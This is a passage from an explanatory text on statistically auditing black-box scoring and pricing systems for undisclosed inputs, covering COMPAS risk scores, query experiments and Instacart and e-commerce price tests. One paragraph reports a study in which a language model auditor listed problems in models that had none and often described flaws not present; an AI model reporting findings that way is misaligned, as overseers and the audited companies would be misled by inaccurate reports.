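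|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + 10X + 5Z | Exact | 5.0 (0.04) | 0.3, from rounding | No |
| 50 + 10X + 5W | Exact | 3.5 (0.36) | 2.9 | No |
| 50 + 10X | With errors | 1.7 (0.50) | 4.2 | Yes |

If the program uses neighbourhood and the auditor has measured everything exactly, income and neighbourhood together account for the whole score. Near-zero scatter is therefore strong evidence that the program uses neighbourhood, or something that almost determines it. Scatter of a few points is harder to interpret, because the noisy neighbourhood index described earlier would give a coefficient of 3.2 and scatter of 2.4 points, close to the figures for the phone.

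Whether the program uses the phone or neighbourhood, the list of inputs is incomplete, and that may be all the auditor needs to show. To identify the missing input, she could add the phone variable to the regression. If the program uses the phone, the coefficient on neighbourhood falls to zero. If it uses neighbourhood and she has measured neighbourhood well, the coefficient on the phone falls to zero instead. But if she has measured both badly, both coefficients may stay significant, and there may be other candidates she has not measured. If she can query the system, varying the suspected input is a more decisive test.

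Recording errors are more serious because they can make a truthful list of inputs look incomplete. If a model uses income but not neighbourhood, and income is recorded with error, neighbourhood can still help predict the model's output because it carries some of the information about real income that the recorded figure misses. A more flexible regression cannot remove this effect.

Sajadi (2026), in *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error*, proves that the data alone cannot show whether two variables are independent given the true value of a third that is measured with error. In one example, three normally distributed variables each have an observed variance of 1. The first two have a correlation of 0.18 with each other and of 0.3 with the third, which contains the measurement error. If the error variance is 0.5, the covariance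 of the first two given the third's true value is 0.18 − 0.3²/0.5 = 0, so they are independent. If the error variance is 0.25, that covariance is 0.18 − 0.3²/0.75 = 0.06, so they are dependent. The observed distribution is the same in both cases.

Sajadi's remedy is to bound the size of the error with outside evidence, such as repeated measurements. The auditor calculates the largest association that errors within this bound could produce, and rejects the documented formula only if the association in the data is clearly larger. Suppose she checks some incomes against the lender's application forms and finds that the error variance is at most 0.25. If the documented formula is right, errors can produce a coefficient on Z of up to about 1.7 points. A program that also added 5Z would give a coefficient of about 6.7 in the same records, well above 1.7.

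### Direct use and indirect influence

All these tests hold the declared inputs fixed, because a list of inputs is incomplete only if the program uses something else directly. Many audits also cover indirect influence. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of redlining, in which American lenders excluded race from their decisions but used the zip code, which is closely linked to race in segregated cities. Race therefore influenced the decisions through a variable that the lender might well have declared.

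Their method measures the total influence of a feature, direct and indirect. The auditor changes the other inputs just enough that the feature cannot be predicted from them, removes the feature itself, and runs the model on the altered cases. The more the model's predictions change or lose accuracy, the greater the feature's influence. The feature does not have to be an input to the model.

In a test with artificial data, Adler and colleagues gave each item a number A, along with B = 2A and C = −A. A decision tree learned to classify the items perfectly with a single split on A. When they removed the information in A, B or C in turn, accuracy fell to 50–53% each time, about as good as guessing. With an older method by Henelius and colleagues, which shuffles one feature at a time, only A mattered. Both results are correct, but an auditor who took the drops in accuracy as evidence of undisclosed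 inputs would wrongly accuse the tree's owner of using B and C.

The difference also appeared in American census data, where a decision tree predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Shuffling people's recorded sex changed almost none of the tree's predictions, but removing the information about sex from all the inputs changed about 13% of the predictions. Sex had almost no direct influence on the predictions, but inputs such as marital status and relationship carried information about sex.

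*CAFÉ* (2025) also tests whether a feature that a model should have forgotten still influences it. The test can identify the channels through which any influence persists, but the auditor must supply a causal model of how the feature affects the other inputs.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) presents CONDOR, a method for testing black-box rankings, such as lists of job candidates. CONDOR removes whatever the task-relevant features explain from both the ranking and a protected attribute, such as gender. It then uses distance correlation to measure the association that remains, which can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. In Ferrara's experiments with artificial and real data, CONDOR outperformed established statistical methods. A remaining association with gender does not prove that the system uses gender itself, because the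 association could come from an undisclosed input such as career breaks.

The two questions can have opposite answers for the same lender. Suppose the score is 50 + 10X and the neighbourhood index Z is 0.6X + 0.8V. Neighbourhood alone then predicts 36% of the variation in scores, even though the declared list is complete. Now suppose the program also adds 5Z to the score, and Z is independent of income. Neighbourhood then has no indirect influence, because incomes carry no information about it. An auditor who applied Adler and colleagues' method to the declared inputs would find no influence, even though the list is incomplete.

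## Two tests on recorded scores from COMPAS, a proprietary crime-risk model

American courts and jails use COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, to estimate whether a person will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps the calculation secret. Outsiders can still study the scores because ProPublica obtained thousands of them from Broward County, Florida, and published them with the defendants' ages, races and criminal records. One research team looked for signs that COMPAS uses variables missing from this data. Another tested whether age affects the scores the way Northpointe says it does.

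COMPAS has a general score for the risk of any new offence and a violence score for the risk of a violent one. For each, the software computes a raw score, which can take any value, and converts it to a decile from 1 to 10 by ranking the person against a reference group. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012) lists eight reference groups, four of men and four of women. A man and a woman with the same raw score can therefore get different deciles.

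In a guide for practitioners, Northpointe (2011) published an equation for the violence score. In algebraic notation, it is:

Violence score = w₁H + w₂E + w₃N − w₄A − w₅F.

A is the person's current age and F is the age at first arrest. H (history of violence), E (vocation/education) and N (history of noncompliance) are subscales, each combining the answers to several questions. History of noncompliance, for instance, includes whether the person was on probation or parole at the time of the current offence. The five weights, w₁ to w₅, can differ from one another. The equation is linear in age, but it does not give the slope because Northpointe did not publish the weights.

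Northpointe's descriptions of other scores are vaguer. For the general score, the guide gives no equation, only a list of "primary factors": criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. Age is not on the list, but a list of primary factors need not be complete. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) says that the scale for the risk of missing a court date is "based largely on" several factors. Finding another input would not contradict either description.

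### Errors that two models share

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, fitted one model to predict each defendant's COMPAS decile from the recorded variables, and another to predict from the same variables whether the defendant reoffended. If a variable affects both the score and reoffending but is missing from the records, both models will tend to be wrong about the same people, so the researchers tested whether the two models' errors were correlated.

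Suppose the records omit people's work history. A third of defendants have a poor work history, which adds 2 points to their scores and raises their chance of reoffending from 40% to 50%. Another third have a good one, which subtracts 2 points and lowers the chance to 30%. Work history affects neither for the remaining third. Without this variable, a model of the scores would predict the same score for otherwise identical people, and a model of reoffending would give them all a 40% chance. The two models' errors would have a correlation of about 0.17.

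This resembles the generalised covariance measure, with reoffending in place of the suspected input. The auditor does not need to guess which variable is missing, because reoffending carries some information about every variable that predicts it.

For COMPAS, the 95% interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. Two rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme values, gave intervals of 0.10 to 0.14 and 0.08 to 0.10. Tan and colleagues ran the same test on three other scores: the Chicago police's score for the risk of involvement in a shooting, loan ratings from the online lender Lending Club, and a simple score for whether people stopped by New York police had a weapon. None of those intervals went above 0.03, and most included zero.

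COMPAS was also hard to imitate. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 2.11 points on the ten-point scale for a linear model, 2.02 for a random forest, and 2.01 for the main model, which added up a separate curve for each variable. Adding interactions between pairs of variables lowered the main model's error to 2.00. If all ten deciles were equally common, predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 2.87, and an error of 2 would leave nearly half of the variation in scores unexplained.

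Tan and colleagues had fewer than 7,000 cases with known outcomes, so they checked whether more data would help. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. They concluded that missing variables were a more pressing problem than the small number of cases.

### Scores with known inputs

In two of the other cases, Tan and colleagues knew which inputs the score used. The New York score gave 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 point for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 point for a bulge in clothing. Tan and colleagues computed the score for 126,457 stops and fitted a model with 40 variables. The model recovered these three weights and gave every other variable a weight of zero.

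The Chicago police released 16 variables and stated that their score used only eight of them. Tan and colleagues included all 16 in the model that imitated the score. It gave weight to the eight declared inputs and practically none to the other eight, which included race and sex. Their model of actual shootings did use those other eight, so the variables contained relevant information that the score apparently ignored. Because the data included all the declared inputs, the researchers could test whether the score also used any of the other eight variables, and the results agreed with the police's statement.

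The same two cases can also be used to check the missing-variable test for false alarms, since no declared input was missing from either data set. For Chicago, the intervals for the two rank correlations were 0.01 to 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.02. Both exclude zero, so by the usual rule the test falsely detected a missing variable. Tan and colleagues saw little evidence of one, which is reasonable for such small correlations. But an auditor who ignores small correlations has to decide how large a correlation must be to count as evidence.

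Neither case shows the test's power. The researchers could have estimated it by deleting one of the eight declared inputs from the Chicago data and checking whether the correlation rose, but they did not report doing so.

### Why the COMPAS correlation is weak evidence of an undisclosed input

The test cannot detect an input that changes people's scores without predicting reoffending, however large its effect on the scores. Such an input adds to the imitation errors but creates no error that the two models share. Defendants arguably have the most reason to object to this kind of input, since it raises some people's scores without making the predictions more accurate.

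The result also depends on whether the auditor keeps the signs of the errors. In the formula in *Distill-and-Compare*, both errors are distances, which have no sign. Dropping the signs in the work-history example would reduce the correlation from 0.17 to zero, because people with good and poor work histories would all have score errors of 2 points, but their outcome errors would be the same average size as everyone else's.

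If the errors are unsigned, they can correlate even when no missing variable predicts reoffending. If a model correctly gives one group a 10% chance of reoffending and another a 50% chance, its errors average 0.18 in size for the first group and 0.5 for the second. Imitation errors may also be smaller among low-risk people, because no decile is below 1. If Tan and colleagues did keep the signs, their result means that people whose decile was 2 points higher than the records predicted reoffended roughly 5 or 6 percentage points more often than expected.

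Both models may instead mishandle variables they do have. Suppose very young defendants with long records are an especially high risk, and COMPAS scores them accordingly. Two models that add up separate effects of age and criminal record would both make predictions that are too low for these people. A random forest can learn such combinations, but it imitated COMPAS no better than the simpler models, so missed combinations probably explain little of the 2-point error, though they could still contribute to a correlation of 0.10.

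The outcome data were also flawed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in the files ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. The error could distort the model of reoffending, but not the scores themselves.

A variable missing from the records may still appear in the documentation. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, compared the available data with the questions that Northpointe assigns to each subscale. They found large gaps, even after adding the county's probation records to ProPublica's data.

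| Subscale | Score that uses it | Questions covered by the data |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General | 4 of 4 |
| History of noncompliance | Violence | 3 of 5 |
| History of violence | Violence | 8 of 9 |
| Vocation/education | Both | 0 of 12 |
| Substance abuse | General | 0 of 10 |

The data contain no answers about work, education or drug use, which COMPAS openly uses and which may well predict reoffending. We would therefore expect the correlation Tan and colleagues found even if Northpointe's documentation were complete. It would count against the documentation only if it remained after an auditor added every declared input to both models.

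Tan and colleagues also compared the two models variable by variable. The model that imitated COMPAS gave women a higher risk, and men a lower one, than actual reoffending warranted. Sex does not appear in the violence equation, but this difference could arise without sex being an undisclosed input to the raw score. If women's raw scores tend to be lower and the county ranks women only against other women, a woman will get a higher decile than a man with the same raw score.

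### The lowest score at each age

Rudin and colleagues studied the effect of age without the missing answers. They used raw scores, which should contain no noise apart from typing errors. Northpointe says it checks the software's calculations against a separate statistical package.

Suppose a score is −0.05 × age, plus 0, 1 or 2 points for problems at work, and the auditor has no data on work. If these problems add an average of 1.5 points at age 20 and 0.5 at age 60, the average score falls by 0.075 a year, so a regression on age would exaggerate the effect of age. But problems at work can only raise the score, so if at least one person of each age has none, the lowest score at each age is exactly −0.05 × age.

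For COMPAS, the method needs four assumptions:

- The raw score is a sum of separate terms for age, age at first arrest and each subscale.
- Only the two age terms can lower the score.
- At any given age, the lowest possible score belongs to someone whose first arrest came at that age and whose subscales add nothing.
- For most ages, the data include such a person.

If the published equation is right, the lowest scores fall along a straight line when plotted against age. For everyone on that line, current age equals age at first arrest, so the slope is the sum of the two age coefficients and the method cannot separate them.

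The third assumption is slightly too strong. According to a table in Northpointe's guide, the lowest recorded totals were 11 for vocation/education and 10 for substance abuse, so these subscales probably add something to everyone's score. This moves the whole edge up by a constant without changing its shape.

The last assumption matters more. Rudin and colleagues confirmed that, at most ages, the data included someone with a first arrest at that age and no criminal history. They could check this fully for criminal involvement, only partly for violence and noncompliance, and not at all for vocation/education and substance abuse, because they had no data on those two.

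To find the edge, the researchers first fitted a smooth curve to the lowest scores. They removed people whose scores were more than 0.05 points below it, assuming that their recorded ages were wrong. This removed fewer than ten people for each score. They then fitted connected straight segments to the lowest scores among people with a first arrest at their current age and no known points on any subscale. There were 100 such people for the general score and 92 for the violence score.

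| Score | Age | Change in the lowest score per year of age |
|---|---|---|
| General | Up to 33.3 | −0.056 |
| General | 33.3 to 50.0 | −0.032 |
| General | Over 50.0 | −0.021 |
| Violence | Up to 21.8 | −0.205 |
| Violence | 21.8 to 34.6 | −0.070 |
| Violence | 34.6 to 48.4 | −0.040 |
| Violence | Over 48.4 | −0.025 |

Rudin and colleagues concluded that both scores are probably nonlinear in age. Each extra year lowers the minimum violence score about eight times as much before age 22 as after 48. The violence result contradicts the guide more clearly, because the guide contains an equation for that score. For the general score, the researchers inferred a straight line from their reading of the documentation. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) reported almost the same slopes in the journal version, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, with −0.033 in place of −0.032.

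The two teams' results differ for the youngest defendants. Tan and colleagues' model gave people aged 18 and 19 low scores, other things being equal, while Rudin and colleagues' lower edge is highest at those ages. Rudin and colleagues object that when a model is fitted only to the recorded variables, its estimated effect of age includes some of the effect of unrecorded answers that vary with age. Tan and colleagues also had little data at these ages, since only 3% of their sample was between 18 and 20.

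The lower edge avoids that problem, but it does not help find hidden inputs. If COMPAS secretly added points for living in certain neighbourhoods, the edge would not move as long as the data included people of every age who lived elsewhere and had no other points.

### Whether a linear formula could produce a bent edge

The Broward edge gets flatter with age, which a mixture of linear versions of COMPAS would not produce. The records might combine several versions, since equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes* mentions many updates since 1996. But if two versions gave falling straight lines, the lowest score at each age would lie on whichever line is lower, and after the lines cross that is the steeper one. The edge would therefore get steeper with age.

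Missing low scorers are a more serious possibility. If nobody of a certain age in the data has the lowest possible subscale totals, the lowest recorded score at that age lies above the true edge. Few people are first arrested at 60, and a retired person may get points for not having a job. An 18-year-old may get points for unfinished education. These effects would raise both ends of a straight edge and make it look like the one that Rudin and colleagues found.

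This explanation is hard to reconcile with the size of the bend. If the violence slope for people in their late twenties continued to age 60, the lowest score there would be about −5.3, but the fitted edge is at about −4.4. For the explanation to hold, everyone aged about 60 in the data, including people with no criminal history, would need at least 0.9 points from the subscales. Rudin and colleagues also found that the edge was smooth, whereas chance gaps in the data would make it ragged. A shortage that grew steadily with age could still leave a smooth edge, and ruling that out would require the answers about work and education.

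The researchers acknowledged that a formula with a linear age term might appear nonlinear when applied to real people. They also did not report a significance level or a margin of error for the bend, so how often the method would reject a correct equation is unknown.

The researchers also looked for individual scores that seemed to contradict the documentation. One man with 28 prior charges, 11 of them for armed robbery, was in the lowest violence decile. In the published equation, a long history of violence can only raise the score, but old age can offset the increase. Northpointe's guide gives the example of a 51-year-old whose history-of-violence score is in the top decile but whose overall violence score is in decile 3.

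Rudin and colleagues argue that scores as low as the man's should be impossible unless someone entered the wrong information or left some out. Such mistakes happen. Glenn Rodríguez, for example, was refused parole after an error on his COMPAS form. The low scores could also be explained by an undisclosed input that lowers the score or by a fault in the county records the researchers used. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by comparing the records with the answers officials had entered for each person.

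### The dispute over race

Race was a suspected input that outsiders could measure. ProPublica had reported that African American defendants received higher COMPAS scores than others of similar age and criminal history. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the conclusion that the scores were racially biased. Equivant's *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* also states that race is not a data element in the assessment.

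Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression and also found a large, statistically significant coefficient on race. They argued that it could be a false alarm caused by the wrong functional form for age, like the false alarm for an expensive district described earlier. African American defendants in the Broward data had a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants, so if a regression models the effect of age poorly, part of that effect can appear in the coefficient on race. In 2018 they wrote that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. They corrected this in the 2020 version, which says that ProPublica used three broad age groups, but they still considered this a poor approximation, especially for younger people.

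For their own comparison, they subtracted the fitted age curve from the general score, then predicted the remainder from criminal history, age and age at first arrest, with and without race. With boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, the error was 0.520 points without race and 0.506 with it. For the violence score, adding race reduced the error from 0.450 to 0.439. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

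Improvements this small can still reflect a noticeable difference between groups. For the general score, the squared error fell from 0.270 to 0.256, so race added a component with a standard deviation of about 0.12 points to the predictions. For two groups of equal size, that is a gap of about 0.24 points, as much as the edge falls over four years of age among people under 33. Including race also reduced the error in all eight of the researchers' comparisons, which applied four methods to each of the two scores.

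A gap of this size would not show that COMPAS uses race. The missing answers about work, education and drug use may differ between racial groups, in which case race would help to predict the scores even if COMPAS never received it. For every model of the scores that used race, Rudin and colleagues found an almost equally accurate one that did not. The recorded scores can therefore be explained without race, but COMPAS may still use it.

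### Northpointe's replies and the rejoinder

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied on Northpointe's behalf to the 2020 article. Rudin, Wang and Coker quoted their main points and responded in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

Jackson and Mendoza objected mainly that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken "a clearly informal description" of the violence score for a complete technical one. They wrote that the guide was for practitioners and that "discussions of appropriate variable transformations are beyond its scope". Rudin and colleagues answered that the description is an equation. They suggested that the correct version might replace age and age at first arrest with undisclosed functions of each, and warned that practitioners and reporters could easily misread the printed version, as they themselves had.

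The guide partly supports both sides. Just before the equation, Northpointe says it multiplies each item by a weight and adds the results, which sounds like the actual calculation. But the example of the 51-year-old is loosely written. It gives him a medium score for vocational and educational problems, then says he has none. It also says his clean compliance record subtracts from his score, whereas in the equation a zero on that subscale would add nothing. The company's web page for a later edition, equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019), calls the guide an "overview".

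Jackson and Mendoza's reply makes a nonlinear age term much more likely, because they defended the equation by saying that the guide leaves out transformations. According to the rejoinder, they also described COMPAS as logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. The printed equation is therefore probably not the exact calculation. But age is a declared input, so a nonlinear age effect would be an undisclosed transformation rather than an undisclosed input.

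Another objection concerned the evidence that the fitted curve captured the whole effect of age. Rudin and colleagues had subtracted the curve from the general score and found that adding age to a boosting model of the remainder reduced the error only from 0.512 to 0.506. Jackson and Mendoza noted that both models included age at first arrest, which carries much of the same information. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and found none. This reply does not fully meet the objection, because the model without age could still have used age at first arrest as a substitute.

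Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. The man with 28 prior charges had seven prior arrests, because one arrest can lead to several charges. Rudin and colleagues had found only a weak relationship between criminal history and the general score when they used charges. When they switched to arrests, they saw a somewhat clearer lower edge, and they accepted that cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on criminal history. An auditor who had stopped at the first analysis might have wrongly accused the company of declaring an input that COMPAS barely uses.

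On secrecy, Jackson and Mendoza wrote that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its risk variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues replied that the person being scored does not have this access. They cited the Wisconsin case of *Loomis*, in which the court required sentencing reports to carry a warning that Northpointe had invoked trade secrecy over how COMPAS weighs its factors. Jackson and Mendoza also accused Rudin and colleagues of confusing the complexity of a method, the complexity of a model, interpretability and secrecy. Rudin and colleagues replied that a model is secret if it is a function that outsiders do not know, however simple. They added that Northpointe was by then trying to make its model public under a patent.

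The remaining argument was about how many inputs COMPAS uses. The 2018 version of the researchers' article says that COMPAS "is based on 137 variables", and the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a US government fact sheet, also lists 137 items. The company, equivant, had already disputed this description in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different article from January 2018. The company said that most of the 137 items measure needs, such as help with housing or employment, and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only".

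Rudin and colleagues changed their wording to "up to 137" in the 2020 article. In the rejoinder, they agreed that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the variables. They still questioned why Northpointe collects so many when some are highly personal, such as whether the defendant's mother was ever arrested, and models with far fewer variables predict about as well.

Much of the difference between 6 and 26 comes from whether each subscale is counted as one input or by its number of questions. The three subscales in the violence equation cover 5, 9 and 12 questions, or 26 in total. Counted as one input each, they bring the equation to five inputs with the two ages, one fewer than the company's figure. In its statement, the company does not name the six inputs or specify which score they are for, so the sixth could be an input that the equation omits, or the figure could describe a different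 score.

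## Experiments with chosen queries

The outsiders who studied COMPAS had no record of defendants' answers about work and drug use, so they could not compare people who had given the same answers. An auditor with query access could submit the same questionnaire answers as if from two different counties and compare the scores. The answers could not explain any difference between them.

This comparison needs no regression, so neither a curved income scale nor errors in the income records can cause a false alarm. When two queries contain the same income, the program's treatment of income affects both scores equally. If the lender's program computes 50 + 10X + 5Z, two queries with the same income differ by

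(50 + 10X + 5z) − (50 + 10X + 5z′) = 5(z − z′).

The difference would be the same if the program capped the points for income or bent the income scale.

An auditor who chooses the inputs can also break the link between income and neighbourhood that hides the index 0.6X + 0.8V from RESET, by submitting the same income from a rich neighbourhood and from a poor one. She can repeat an exact income as often as she likes, so Shah and Peters's theorem is not an obstacle.

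### Replicate queries

The simplest experiment tests the claim that a fixed, deterministic model uses the declared inputs alone.

1. The auditor chooses one set of declared inputs.
2. She submits it from n different contexts, varying the account, device, location and time.
3. If any two outputs differ, the claim is false.

A truthful company always passes, so the test's size, the probability of rejecting a true claim, is zero. A failure shows that some part of the company's claim is false, but not necessarily the list of inputs. Outputs would also differ if the company updated the model between two queries, or if the model used a random draw, which can look like an undisclosed input.

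How many contexts she needs depends on how often context matters. Suppose a fraction q of contexts changes the output. If she samples contexts independently, all n give the usual output with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing a difference, this probability must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q), or roughly 3/q.

| Share of contexts that change the output | Contexts needed for 95% detection |
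|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the output is the same in all 299 contexts, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of contexts change it. This holds only for the declared inputs she submitted and the kinds of context she sampled. The test would not detect a hidden input that stayed constant in all her queries.

The contexts must also be independent with respect to the input being tested for. For example, 299 phones on one office network provide 299 devices but only one location.

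The choice of declared inputs can change q greatly. If the program adds 5XZ, the neighbourhood has no effect on someone with an average income, so replicates at X = 0 would never reveal it. An auditor who sees only approvals and refusals should work near the pass mark, which she can find by raising the income in small steps until the decision changes. If the program adds 5Z, an applicant with a documented score of 65 is refused only when the index is below −3. This happens in about 0.13% of contexts if the index is normally distributed, so the auditor would need about 2,200 of them. At X = 0, half of the contexts lead to a refusal, so six are enough, because all six would give the same decision only 3% of the time.

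### Paired experiments on one context field

Many companies do not promise fixed outputs. Prices change during the day, and some programs draw random numbers, so a single difference between outputs proves little. The auditor can still test whether a particular context field, such as the type of device, affects the output.

1. She prepares two sessions with the same declared inputs and makes them as alike as she can.
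2. She tosses a coin to decide which session reports a phone and which reports a laptop.
3. She sends both queries at the same moment, so that a change in prices affects both.
4. She subtracts the laptop's output from the phone's.
5. She repeats this with fresh sessions and averages the differences.

If the device has no effect, the opposite coin toss would have reversed the sign of that pair's difference without changing its size. The auditor can therefore reverse the signs at random thousands of times and count how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. This permutation test requires no assumption about how the outputs vary, because the coin tosses make it valid.

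Six pairs have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs. If the phone's price is higher in all six, only that pattern and its opposite are as extreme, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, which misses the 5% level.

Noisy outputs require more pairs. Suppose the lender's score is 50 + 10X + 5R, where R is a fresh random draw with standard deviation 1, and the program secretly adds 2 points for phones. The difference within a pair averages 2 points, with a standard deviation of about 7. The auditor needs about 100 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level.

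Testing many fields requires a stricter significance level, as it did with suspected inputs in recorded data. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of fields. With 20 fields, detecting the phone effect would take about 190 pairs instead of 100.

As in recorded data, opposite effects on rich and poor applicants can cancel out, so the auditor should plan to analyse the two groups separately. Testing one field at a time can also miss an effect that depends on a combination of fields. For example, if all her sessions come from inside the city, she would miss a surcharge that applies only to phone users outside it.

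### What queries recover when every input is declared

Chosen queries can also recover a model's formula. In Liu and Yang's audit of 32 stroke models, GPT-6 Astra wrote surrogates with an average R² of 0.976 and missed the planted flaw in 3 of 72 runs. All three misses involved the same model and the smallest of the reversed risk factors. A typical run took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls, each of which could request predictions for many imaginary patients.

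Access to the models' internals added little. For two neural networks, the language model also received the weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes. Its surrogates then had an average R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone. The surrogates had a median of 128 terms. A human analyst's simpler surrogate had 42 terms and an average R² of 0.959.

The language model's lists of problems were less reliable. Of the reports that could be checked, 15% described problems that were not found in the tested model. The language model listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, and its lists were longer on average for these models than for flawed ones. Much of this came from small steps that tree-based models naturally contain. A company with a sound model could therefore face a long list of accusations, though further queries can check each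 one.

The study does not test for undisclosed inputs, because the prompt named all 25 inputs that the models used. It also named the three kinds of problem to look for. The study shows that an auditor can recover functional form when she can set every input. To test for undisclosed inputs, researchers could add a 26th variable that the tool sets itself, for instance from the time of the call. To detect it, the language model would have to think of submitting the same patient twice.

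### Grocery prices on Instacart

*Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes what was in effect a replicate test in which the contexts were different people. Groundwork Collaborative, an American think tank, worked on it with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In five tests in September 2025, volunteers opened the grocery platform Instacart at the same time, chose the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts. They sent in screenshots and did not buy anything. Of 437 participants, 193 submitted screenshots complete and correct enough to analyse.

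Almost three-quarters of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. One basket at a Safeway store in Seattle cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper. Item, store and time alone therefore did not determine the price.

The researchers also narrowed down the possible causes. To remove delivery costs, they had shoppers choose store pick-up or, in the Target tests, enter the store's address. In one test, 14 of the shoppers whose data they used sat in the same conference room, and the results looked the same as those from the online tests. Prices could therefore vary even when shoppers were in the same place.

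Shoppers also fell into a few groups that saw identical prices for the whole basket. At a Target store in Saint Paul, seven groups covered nearly everyone. This rules out a separate random draw for each item and shopper, so something must have linked each shopper's prices across items. If 14 items each had two equally likely prices drawn separately, there would be 16,384 possible sets of prices, and two shoppers would almost never see the same one.

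The researchers compared average prices by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, and also ran regressions. The differences between groups were small and not statistically significant. This result is weaker evidence than the price differences themselves, because the researchers did not assign these traits and could test only those their survey covered. They also lacked shopping histories for the Safeway tests.

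The sample could also have missed small effects. Basket totals at a Target in North Canton, Ohio, had a standard deviation of about $2. If the other tests had a similar spread, comparing one half of the 193 shoppers with the other would detect an average gap of $1 about nine times in ten, but would detect a 50-cent gap less than four times in ten.

Instacart told the researchers that ten retailers took part and that it assigned customers to price groups at random, by product category and location, without using personal or demographic data. It added that consumer goods makers that use its advertising product "may use behavioral data" for discounts and promotions. The regressions are consistent with random assignment but do not prove it.

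Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge, and that it had been testing how large the charge should be. The experiment had led Instacart to disclose a part of the pricing process that shoppers could not see.

On 22 December 2025, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests. It now says that two families who shop for the same items at the same time and store "see the same prices — period." An auditor can test this claim with replicate queries. In the Seattle test, 8% of shoppers had the lowest total. If a different price still reached that share, a test with 36 shoppers would have a 95% chance of revealing it.

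The claim does not cover discounts. Retailers and food brands can still test promotions on Instacart's customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for information about its pricing under a state law that requires companies to disclose when they use personal data to set prices. If a seller covered by that law gives no notice, that amounts to claiming that personal data do not affect the price.

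### Finding the field that changes a price

To find out which context field matters, an auditor needs accounts she controls. In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014) studied 16 American shopping and travel sites, first with real people and then with artificial accounts.

In the first part, 300 people ran a fixed set of searches in their own browsers. Each time, the researchers' server repeated the search twice without cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor. All three searches were sent at the same time from the same internet address. Differences between the two cookie-free searches measured noise from causes such as changes in stock or inconsistencies between data centres. If a person's results differed from a cookie-free search more often than the cookie-free searches differed from each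 other, the researchers attributed the excess to personalisation.

The researchers found evidence of personalisation on four general retailers and five travel sites. One participant saw a hotel listed at $633, while both cookie-free searches listed it at $565. But the participants differed in too many ways for the researchers to identify the cause.

In the second part, they created accounts that differed in one feature at a time. Each experiment also included a duplicate of one account to measure noise.

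| Site | Feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | Being logged in | About 5% of hotels cost less, by $12 on average |
| Travelocity | Apple mobile browser | About 5% of hotels cost about $15 less |
| Home Depot | Android browser | About 6% of products had different prices, on average about $0.41 higher |
| Priceline | Past clicks and bookings | Hotels appeared in a different order, with no change in prices |

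Expedia was randomly sorting visitors into three groups and using cookies to keep them there. Some groups saw more expensive hotels at the top of the page. An account that cleared its cookies after every request kept moving between groups. Results for a Windows 7 account and its duplicate overlapped by only about 40%, while results for the Windows 7 account and a Windows XP account overlapped by about 90%. Without the duplicate, an auditor might have blamed the operating system for the small difference between the Windows 7 and Windows XP results.

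This is also why an auditor should not treat repeated queries from one account as independent contexts. An account that runs 20 searches a day for ten days makes 200 queries, but if the cookie keeps it in one group, the auditor has sampled the groups only once. She needs to create many new accounts and randomly assign the feature she is testing to them.

Orbitz confirmed that it and Cheaptickets offered discounts to members. It objected to a description of price discrimination as "anti-consumer", and the researchers removed it. Expedia confirmed that it experimented on visitors. It denied varying rental car prices between customers but could not explain the differences the researchers had found.

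Hannak and colleagues stress that their method can find personalisation but cannot show that a site has none, because a site might use features they did not test. In their own study, for example, real users of Newegg and Sears received personalised results that none of the artificial accounts reproduced.

### Pictures that only software can see

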